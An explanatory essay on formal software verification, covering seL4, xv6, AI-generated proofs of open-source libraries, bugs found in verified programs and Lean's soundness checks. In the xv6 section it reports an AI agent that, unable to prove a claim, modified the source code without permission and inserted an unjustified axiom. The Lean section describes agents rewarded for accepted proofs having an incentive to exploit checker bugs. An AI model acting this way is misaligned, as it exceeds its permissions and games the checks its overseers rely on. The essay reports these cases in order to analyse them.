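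Aircraft manufacturers can also replace some tests with proofs. RTCA and EUROCAE set the conditions in DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false, although it may raise false alarms or fail to reach a conclusion.

A manufacturer that replaces tests with proofs loses the tests' coverage measurements. It must instead show that its proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code. If the proofs are about the source code, the manufacturer must also show that they still hold for the compiled program. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof about code can't be used to detect a badly connected circuit.

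Airbus had started earlier. Jean Souyris of Airbus and colleagues described in 2009 how the company proved individual C functions correct in some of the A380's most critical software instead of unit-testing them. Airbus also uses tools that calculate upper limits on running time and memory use. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from French academic researchers, showed automatically that the A340's primary flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero or an array index out of range. Such a result needs no specification beyond the rules of the language, so it is much easier to obtain than a proof that the aircraft responds correctly. For the same reason, it would not have exposed the bad requirement in Boeing's MCAS.

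### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the general and software parts of its successor closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

In the software part, IEC (2026) clarifies the requirements on formal methods for every phase of development and adds requirements for development tools. It also extends the rules for reusing existing software to the two highest levels. According to IEC's summary (2026), the general part sets out how independent the people who check the work must be.

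Both parts distinguish more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the "systematic capability" of a component, which grades how well its developers guarded against design faults. A supplier can therefore state how carefully it developed a program without implying that anyone has measured its failure rate. The new edition also defines which kinds of AI software it covers. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716, is meant to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning without changing the technical requirements.

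## What the correctness proof of the seL4 kernel covers

Matra's proofs for line 14 did not cover the system software underneath the control program. The most privileged part of such software is the operating-system kernel, which divides processor time and memory among programs and carries messages between them. The kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can break any guarantee about the programs running on it. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a computer-checked proof that the C code of a kernel named seL4 matches its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that, to their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

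### A kernel small enough to prove

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it keeps only the functions that need full privileges. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Linux has tens of millions of lines, far too many for a proof of this kind in 2009.

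The kernel controls those programs through capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, together with the right to use it in certain ways. A program can't access an object without a capability for it.

The team also designed seL4 to make the proof easier. The kernel runs on a single processor core and keeps interrupts switched off most of the time, so its steps happen in a predictable order. It checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points in long operations. Simplifying a kernel for proof can slow it down, and a 1970s project at UCLA made its kernel about ten times slower this way. seL4 sends a message in 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, although in 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast message-sending code that seL4 used to achieve this.

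### Refinement

The proof establishes refinement, as in the B method: every behaviour of the program is one that the specification allows.

seL4's scheduler, which decides what runs next, makes a good small example. Its abstract specification allows it to pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. Suppose threads A and B are ready while C is waiting for a message. The specification then allows three results: A, B or the idle thread.

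To simplify slightly, the code keeps a list of threads for each priority and picks the first thread from the highest-priority list that isn't empty. If A has the higher priority, the code always picks A. The specification allows other choices, but refinement lets the code narrow them. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would also satisfy this specification, just as a train that never opens its doors satisfies the one in the B example.

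To prove that the code never picks C, the team needs a condition that links the two descriptions, such as "every thread on the lists is ready to run". The proof then has two parts:

- If the condition holds and the scheduler runs, it picks a thread from the lists, which must be ready, or the idle thread if the lists are empty. The specification allows both.
- Every other kernel operation keeps the condition true. When A starts waiting for a message, for example, the kernel has to take A off its list.

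If a programmer forgets to take A off the list, the second part fails at exactly that operation. A tester would see nothing wrong until the scheduler picked A.

The real proof follows the same pattern for everything the kernel does. If the code and the specification start in linked states, then for every step the code takes, the specification must allow a step that leaves them linked again. Every run of the code, however long, therefore matches a run the specification allows. In the proof, user programs can change their own data in any way between calls to the kernel, so the result holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

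### From specification to machine code

The team linked the abstract specification to the C code through a second, more detailed specification. To produce it, the team first wrote a working prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. A tool then translated the prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proofs. Programmers wrote the C version by hand so that it would run fast. One proof shows that the detailed specification refines the abstract one, and another shows that the C code refines the detailed specification. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification.

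| Description of the kernel | Lines in Isabelle | Lines of proof linking it to the one above | Effort on that proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | – | – |
| Detailed specification | 13,000 | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| C code | 15,000 | 55,000 | Under 3 person-years |

Most of the work on the upper proof went into conditions like the one about the scheduler's lists. The team proved that more than 150 such conditions remain true after every kernel operation. The whole proof implies that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, every call to it eventually returns, and no input from a program can overflow a kernel buffer.

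In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so the team had to trust the compiler. One way to avoid this is to prove the compiler correct, as the CompCert developers did. The seL4 team instead used automatic tools to prove that the machine code of a particular compiled kernel correctly implements the C code, first for 32-bit Arm processors in 2013. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the same result for RISC-V, an open processor design and the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof.

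### Effort and defects

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team repeating the work for a new kernel would need 8 person-years for code and proof together, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of this size. They also cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for an EAL6 evaluation, or $87 million for seL4.

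Student projects and work on an x86 version had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof about that code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. This shows that people can use a working kernel without noticing many of its defects. It doesn't show how proof compares with thorough testing, because the first 16 defects were found through use and not in a planned test campaign.

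None of the 144 was a flaw in the algorithm. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update. On Arm processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for zero instead. Many of these mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The team had found the deeper errors earlier, when it linked the two specifications. That work led to about 500 changes in them, roughly half of which fixed bugs in the design.

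Every later change to the kernel needs a change to the proof. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, the design and code took a day and the proof less than a week. Adding a new kind of capability for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but the proof took about a person-year because the change broke conditions that the rest of the proof relied on.

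### Integrity and confidentiality

The team calls its 2009 result functional correctness. This result doesn't by itself show that the specification is secure, but the team later proved two security properties of the specification. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains these properties using a policy that lists what each component of a system may do to the others.

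Integrity means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it. If component A has only the right to send messages to component B, A can change only its own data, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting. The proof also shows that A can never acquire more rights than the policy gives it.

Confidentiality means that no component can learn anything about another without permission. It is harder to prove because refinement doesn't preserve it automatically. Suppose the abstract scheduler may pick either thread A or thread B. Code that picks A when a secret bit is 0 and B when it is 1 would be a valid refinement, but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the bit. For the confidentiality proof, seL4 therefore divides time among groups of programs on a fixed schedule.

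Developers had to build a single timetable into the kernel for the whole life of a system, which was inconvenient. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company that extends and maintains the seL4 proofs, delivered a verified version that can load different timetables for different phases, such as start-up and normal operation (Proofcraft, 2026).

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that have to hold for the theorems to apply to a real machine:

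- The hardware works as documented. The proof says nothing about a kernel on a faulty chip, or one whose memory a cosmic ray has changed, as may have happened in the A320 event.
- The assembly code is correct. The Arm version has about 340 lines of it, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly. Processors keep copies of recently used data and address translations, and the kernel has to clear copies that are out of date.
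- The boot code brings the kernel into a correct starting state. This covers about 1,200 lines. The team once proved the design of an earlier version but not the current code.
- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team proved the conditions that it believes are needed for this, but Isabelle doesn't force that list of conditions to be complete.
- Devices don't overwrite the kernel. Many disk and network controllers can write to memory without going through the processor, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA). Drivers for such devices need their own proofs, or the system has to do without DMA.
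- For confidentiality only, programs have no way to leak data except those in the mathematical model. The team knows that this is false, because a program can signal to another by varying how long something takes. The proof covers leaks through stored data in the kernel, but not through timing.

The theorems also depend on Isabelle checking the proofs correctly, which the team considers a much smaller risk than any item on the list.

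Of the assumptions made in 2009, later work has fully removed only trust in the compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, and only on some processors. The seL4 team reports on its website that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but that developers have found small defects in every kind of code the proof leaves out, including the boot code. One would expect this if the proof is sound.

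### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 runs on several types of processor and has optional features, and each combination needs its own proof. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists them. Proofcraft has since added confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, in August 2026, and functional correctness for the real-time version on RISC-V, in June.

| Version of the kernel | C code matches specification | Machine code matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
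|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No | No |

The RISC-V entry for machine code is based on Heiser's announcement and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, because the list of configurations doesn't mention it. The real-time version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely, which car makers need. Proofcraft is now adapting that version's proof to 64-bit Arm. Versions that run one kernel across several cores have no correctness proof.

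A company can therefore truthfully call seL4 a verified kernel while running a version that has few or none of the proofs. June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, warns users of this in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* Even a version with the proofs isolates programs only if someone has set up their capabilities correctly.

### Attackers on a helicopter

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, while a separate flight computer controls the aircraft.

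In 2013 the attackers, known as the red team, broke into the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party software, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They put the existing Linux-based software inside a virtual machine on top of seL4, then split it into separate compartments. They rewrote the most critical parts in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. They left the camera software on Linux but gave it its own compartment to contain the weaknesses they expected it to have.

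The red team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter without success. The programme then gave the team full control of the camera's compartment, as if an earlier attack had worked, but it couldn't break out of the compartment. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight over Arizona with test pilots aboard. It used malicious camera software to try to change the helicopter's route, and an infected USB device to try to spread a virus through the mission computer. Neither attack affected the flight.

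The test is good evidence that a company can add strong isolation to an existing aircraft, and that most of the work doesn't require proof specialists. The attackers knew the system well and started from inside it, so their failure is more informative than an outsider's would have been.

DARPA goes too far, though, when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck". As late as 2018, the Arm version of seL4 that could host Linux had a proof of functional correctness but not of integrity. The proof for the program that set up the compartments covered only a model of it, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole system as informal. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, and depended on the mission computer to shield it. The requirements also did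 not cover radio jamming or attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity. Six weeks without a successful attack is weak evidence that the system could withstand a government's efforts over several years.

### A proof about a whole machine

A later proof covers much of what the seL4 team had to assume. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) prove properties of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel from MIT. xv6 includes a file system, runs on several cores at once, and was not designed for proof.

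The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich combined the official mathematical model of a RISC-V processor with their own models of shared memory, a disk controller that uses DMA, serial ports and the power switch. In the combined model, the power may fail at any instant, and the machine then restarts with fresh memory and whatever was on the disk.

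Working with bytes keeps the compiler out of the trusted base, since a compiler error would show up as wrong machine code. It also means the proof has to cover whatever code the compiler produced. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360 at one point. The compiler replaced the division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by a huge constant, which has the effect of dividing by 45 when there is no remainder. The proof shows that the answer is always right in this case.

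xv6 saves a group of file changes by writing to disk one block that lists them. The block spans two sectors, and a power failure could leave only one of them written. The proof shows that this does no harm, because the list occupies the first 124 bytes of the block and so always fits in one sector.

With eight cores, events can happen in too many possible orders for anyone to examine them all. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain memory, and no other core or device may access that memory while it does. If two cores each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, and both read it before either writes, it ends at 6 instead of 7. A lock prevents this. In the proof, a core that takes the lock owns the counter until it releases the lock, so the proof can treat the code in between as if it ran alone.

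AI agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote much of the proof text and many of the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the method and worked closely on the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They didn't have to read the finished proofs, because a proof checker called Rocq checked them.

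The researchers had to make sure that the agents proved the right thing. An agent that couldn't prove a claim about creating new files changed xv6's source code on one attempt and added a new axiom on another. The agent had no permission to alter the official source, and the new axiom appeared in an automatic report of every axiom the main theorem depends on. The agent couldn't prove the claim because another part of the file system had a bug. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor model, which is part of the trusted base.

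| | seL4 in 2009 and since | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly code | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 in 2009 | 1.6 million |
| Effort | About 20 person-years by 2009 | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Boot code and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Devices with DMA | Assumed harmless | Covered, using trusted models of the devices |
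| Calls to the kernel always return | Proved | Not proved |
| Programs can't read each other's secrets | Proved for some versions, apart from timing | Not proved |

If both researchers worked full-time throughout, 102 days comes to about seven person-months. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because they built on an existing logic and processor model while the seL4 team had to develop many of its tools. Even so, the agents made it practical to include a level of detail that the seL4 team left out for lack of resources. The xv6 theorem is also weaker in some respects. It restricts which outputs can appear but doesn't guarantee that any will. Its model of memory assumes that each core's writes take effect in order, which RISC-V doesn't require of every chip.

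### Moving trust to the specification

Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that the proof doesn't rule out bugs that the code shares with the specification, but they argued that the specification is much easier to get right. Written in the same notation, it is a third as long as the C code, and it uses simple concepts such as sets of threads instead of pointers and bit patterns. The proof also rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as buffer overflows, regardless of what the specification contains.

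That answer is only partly convincing, because 4,900 lines of formal logic are still a lot to read, and NASA's reviewers had struggled with SIFT's top-level description. The later security proofs strengthen it, because the integrity proof would have failed if the specification had let one program overwrite another's memory without permission. The specification can still be wrong about behaviour that no theorem covers, so the team also tests verified code to check that the specification describes what its developers intended.

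Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose a main theorem that people can judge without understanding the kernel. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that have to survive a restart. But if the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem allows any output, even after a restart, and guarantees only that the kernel stays intact.

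## AI-written proofs for existing software, and bugs found in verified programs

The xv6 project took 102 days and covered one small teaching kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries already in use, produced in collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of the two xv6 researchers, is a co-author.

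### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Someone first has to write an entry point for each library, a short program that passes each block of bytes from the fuzzer to the library.

cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes the data format JSON, has a typical one. Its entry point uses the first four bytes as switches, such as whether to format the output. It gives the remaining bytes to the library as JSON text, has the library write out whatever it understood, and frees the memory. It never checks that the output is right, so the fuzzer notices a bug only if something crashes or a memory checker raises an alarm.

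A fuzzer can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose a library crashes only when eight particular bytes hold one particular value. At a million attempts a second, a fuzzer that guessed blindly would need about 585,000 years to try every combination. Real fuzzers do much better because they record which inputs reach new parts of the code and generate new inputs from those, but they can still miss such a bug for years.

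Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points and replaced the sample with a statement about all inputs:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use at that point. An assertion is a check a programmer wrote into the code.

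The number of inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a proof has to deal with them together. It does this with invariants, as in the B method. Imagine a loop that looks for the end of a piece of quoted text:

WHILE position < length AND text[position] is not a quotation mark: position := position + 1

The invariant is that *position* never exceeds *length*. It holds at the start, when *position* is zero. The loop reads a character only if *position* is below *length*, so the read stays inside the text, and adding one can't take *position* past *length*. This argument works for text of any length. Without the first check, the proof would fail, because the loop would run past the end of text that has no closing quotation mark.

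People had to make few new decisions about what to prove, because OSS-Fuzz contributors had already chosen which functions to call and "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. Rocq also checked the xv6 proof.

### Scale and bugs found

The proofs cover 239 entry points and run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the 2009 proof for seL4. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The project took a few weeks, whereas the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

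Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. These bugs show how much fuzzing can miss, even in code that it tests continuously. They are weaker evidence that finding them required proofs, since AI agents now find many bugs by reading code and running tests. But a bug search can't justify saying that no crash remains, however long it lasts.

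### What the theorems cover

The theorems apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Each program has a single thread, a fixed memory budget and all its library code built into one file. It runs on a mathematical model of the processor and of the parts of Linux that it uses.

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users instead have x86 or Arm processors and load the libraries while the program runs, together with the standard C library glibc. The same C code can behave differently there. For example, C compilers normally treat a plain character as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V, but from −128 to 127 on x86. If a program uses a character from its input to pick an entry from a table of 256, byte 200 picks entry 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it becomes −56 and the program reads memory in front of the table. The RISC-V proof would be valid, but x86 users would still have a memory error.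 Most bugs in C code don't depend on the processor, so the proofs are good evidence for x86 users too, but they are not proofs about the programs those users run.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that follows an x86 program with glibc from start to exit. This is difficult because glibc's code is elaborate and highly tuned. On the team's test machine, glibc used a routine of 316 instructions to compare two pieces of text. The RISC-V version of musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, needs 14. Zellic's theorem assumes one exact processor model, a Linux kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It also doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up.

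The Anthropic theorems don't cover library functions that the entry points never call. They also don't cover logic bugs, which are mistakes that make a program produce wrong answers. A library could misread every file it opened and still exit normally, and a login routine could accept every password without crashing. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

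In some cases, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard. Such a proof can rule out incorrect output, but it requires a specification of what the code should produce.

### Bugs in the unverified parts

Researchers were looking for bugs in verified programs long before AI wrote any of the proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside GCC, LLVM and other compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires.

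Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the results. If five versions print 7 and a sixth prints 9, the sixth compiler is probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point without warning.

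CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in the parts that its proof did not cover, mainly the front end, which reads the source code. The other compilers also had many bugs in the stages that rearrange and optimise a program. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in those stages of CompCert, which the proof covered. By early 2011 CompCert's developers had extended the proof and fixed the reported bugs, and testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong-code bugs in the development version.

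One of CompCert's faults came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of an instruction's offset. The real processor only allows offsets between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The proof was still correct for the model, but the model didn't match the processor. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so it never ran.

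In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a similar study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. The designers had proved that the computers' copies of the data stay consistent in a precisely defined sense. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

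Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and disk. In Verdi, an oversized message could crash a server, and a crash while a server was updating its saved copy of the data could destroy some of that data. Three bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's, for instance, allowed a program to carry out the same client request twice. The last two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover it relied on had crashed.

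The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers stay consistent. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs had done what their designers wanted. But the people who wrote the connecting code had to know exactly what the proofs assumed about disks and networks, and several times they misunderstood those assumptions.

### A bug in the runtime

Lean is both a proof checker and a programming language, so developers can write a program and its proofs together. In 2026 ten AI agents did this for lean-zip, a new version of the zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

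decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of lean-zip in which the programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

They did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit processor, a sum that reaches 2^64 starts again from zero, so when n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then lets the file overrun them. An attacker could trigger this in lean-zip with a ZIP file of only 156 bytes that declares an enormous size for its contents.

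Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug. No proof about lean-zip could have exposed it, because all Lean programs rely on the runtime being correct.

lean-zip had also made itself an easy target. The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs at all, and it passed the declared size to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. If the declared size was merely several billion gigabytes, the program ran out of memory and stopped. A single check in the archive reader would have prevented both problems.

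### Claims that go further than the proof

In early 2026 critics accused Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, of leading users to believe that it had proved more about its libraries than it had. People had recently found several bugs in one of those libraries, libcrux. Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan accepts that developers should resist the temptation to simplify their claims for a wider audience, and announces clearer documentation, but also defends the proofs because none of the bugs was in verified code.

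One of the libcrux bugs was Bhargavan's own mistake, in a routine that replaces special instructions on processors that lack them. His tests never ran the routine because the test machines had the instructions. Another bug was in an unverified wrapper around code from HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use.

HACL* has a similar record. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified source, and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. They have had to correct a specification twice in nine years. Users reported bugs in the unverified C more often, although it makes up little more than 1% of the code. One cause was that processors differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number.

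This record supports the proofs but doesn't fully refute the critics. A customer who installs libcrux uses its wrappers and substitute routines along with the proved algorithms. If the company describes the whole library as verified, the customer has no reason to test the wrappers and substitutes with particular care.

Other companies have had the same problem. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it had partnered with Nethermind Security to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. The "chips" are components that check the steps of a simulated RISC-V processor. After a bug was found, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the verification work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the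 system.

A compiler can also remove a property that the source code had. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker can learn about the key by timing the code. Programmers write it without branches that depend on the key, but a compiler may add such branches to make the code faster. Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen has no proof that the compiled libcrux is free of them. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by language models, avoids the compiler by using assembly code. Its developers report proofs, for six processor families, that every algorithm is correct and that its timing doesn't depend on secrets. Those proofs rely on the developers' own models of the processors.

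### Bugs in the proof checker

A proof checker also has a kernel, unrelated to operating systems, that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. A soundness bug makes the kernel accept an invalid proof, which can do as much damage as the contradictory axioms in SRI's work on SIFT.

In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in its kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in software, including the kernel. A mathematician working in good faith is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI agent rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof has an incentive to look for one. The bugs don't directly affect the Anthropic–Theorem proofs, which use Rocq and its separate kernel.

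de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the response. Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a consistency proof of its own, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean development team. It shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of certain objects in set theory. A contradiction can't be true of anything, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory itself is contradictory. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

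The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the Lean compiler and runtime it relies on. The lean-zip case shows that this is a real weakness. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The translated kernel, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime.

This is N-version programming, with a stronger argument for independence than there was for the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm, but a proof covers that algorithm, and two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. The kernels are still not fully independent, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof and all the kernels implement the same mathematical rules.

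The extra check takes little time for ordinary projects. con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. But AI has already produced a Lean project of more than 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the present method of rechecking doesn't scale to that size.

### Why specifications are now scarce

When a proof took years, people thought hard about what to prove before they started. Writing the proof also exposed bad specifications, as on the SHOLIS project. If an AI agent writes the proof, nobody has to study the specification that closely.

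Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries in weeks partly because their specification already existed. Most useful properties have no existing specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items come out in the order they went in or only that the queue never corrupts memory, whether a request for memory may fail, and whether one operation can interrupt another. The answers depend on what the queue is for.

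An AI agent can also write the specification, but a proof checker can't establish whether it is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave an AI system a deliberately wrong step, the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3^x is never 5. A statement "if A then B" counts as true when A is impossible, so the wrong step became a provable theorem.

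Such errors are common. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. Similar errors occur when models describe real programs. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little in common with etcd's implementation. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct notation but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

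Comparing the description with the real program can catch many of these mistakes. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Python has no precise written definition to use as a specification. The agents tested each translated function against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 the project had covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

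The theorems are about the Lean copies, and testing is the only evidence that these behave like CPython. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar gap when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. They compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the differences were known special cases. Much of the testing in these projects now checks the specification instead of the program.

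### What to check before accepting "verified"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program they have verified. Readers could once rely on reputation, because a verification project took years and other experts examined the result. AI now produces proofs far faster than experts can examine them. To judge a claim, readers can still check a few things without reading the proof.

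The first is the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance, stating that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

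A statement also depends on its definitions, which can be much longer. Xena mentions a theorem about finite groups whose Lean statement is a few lines long but relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In software, the definitions include the model of the processor and operating system. One way to test a specification is to plant a bug that it should forbid and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is too weak. The theorem about lean-zip would fail one version of this test, because a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip therefore has further proofs about the compression format.

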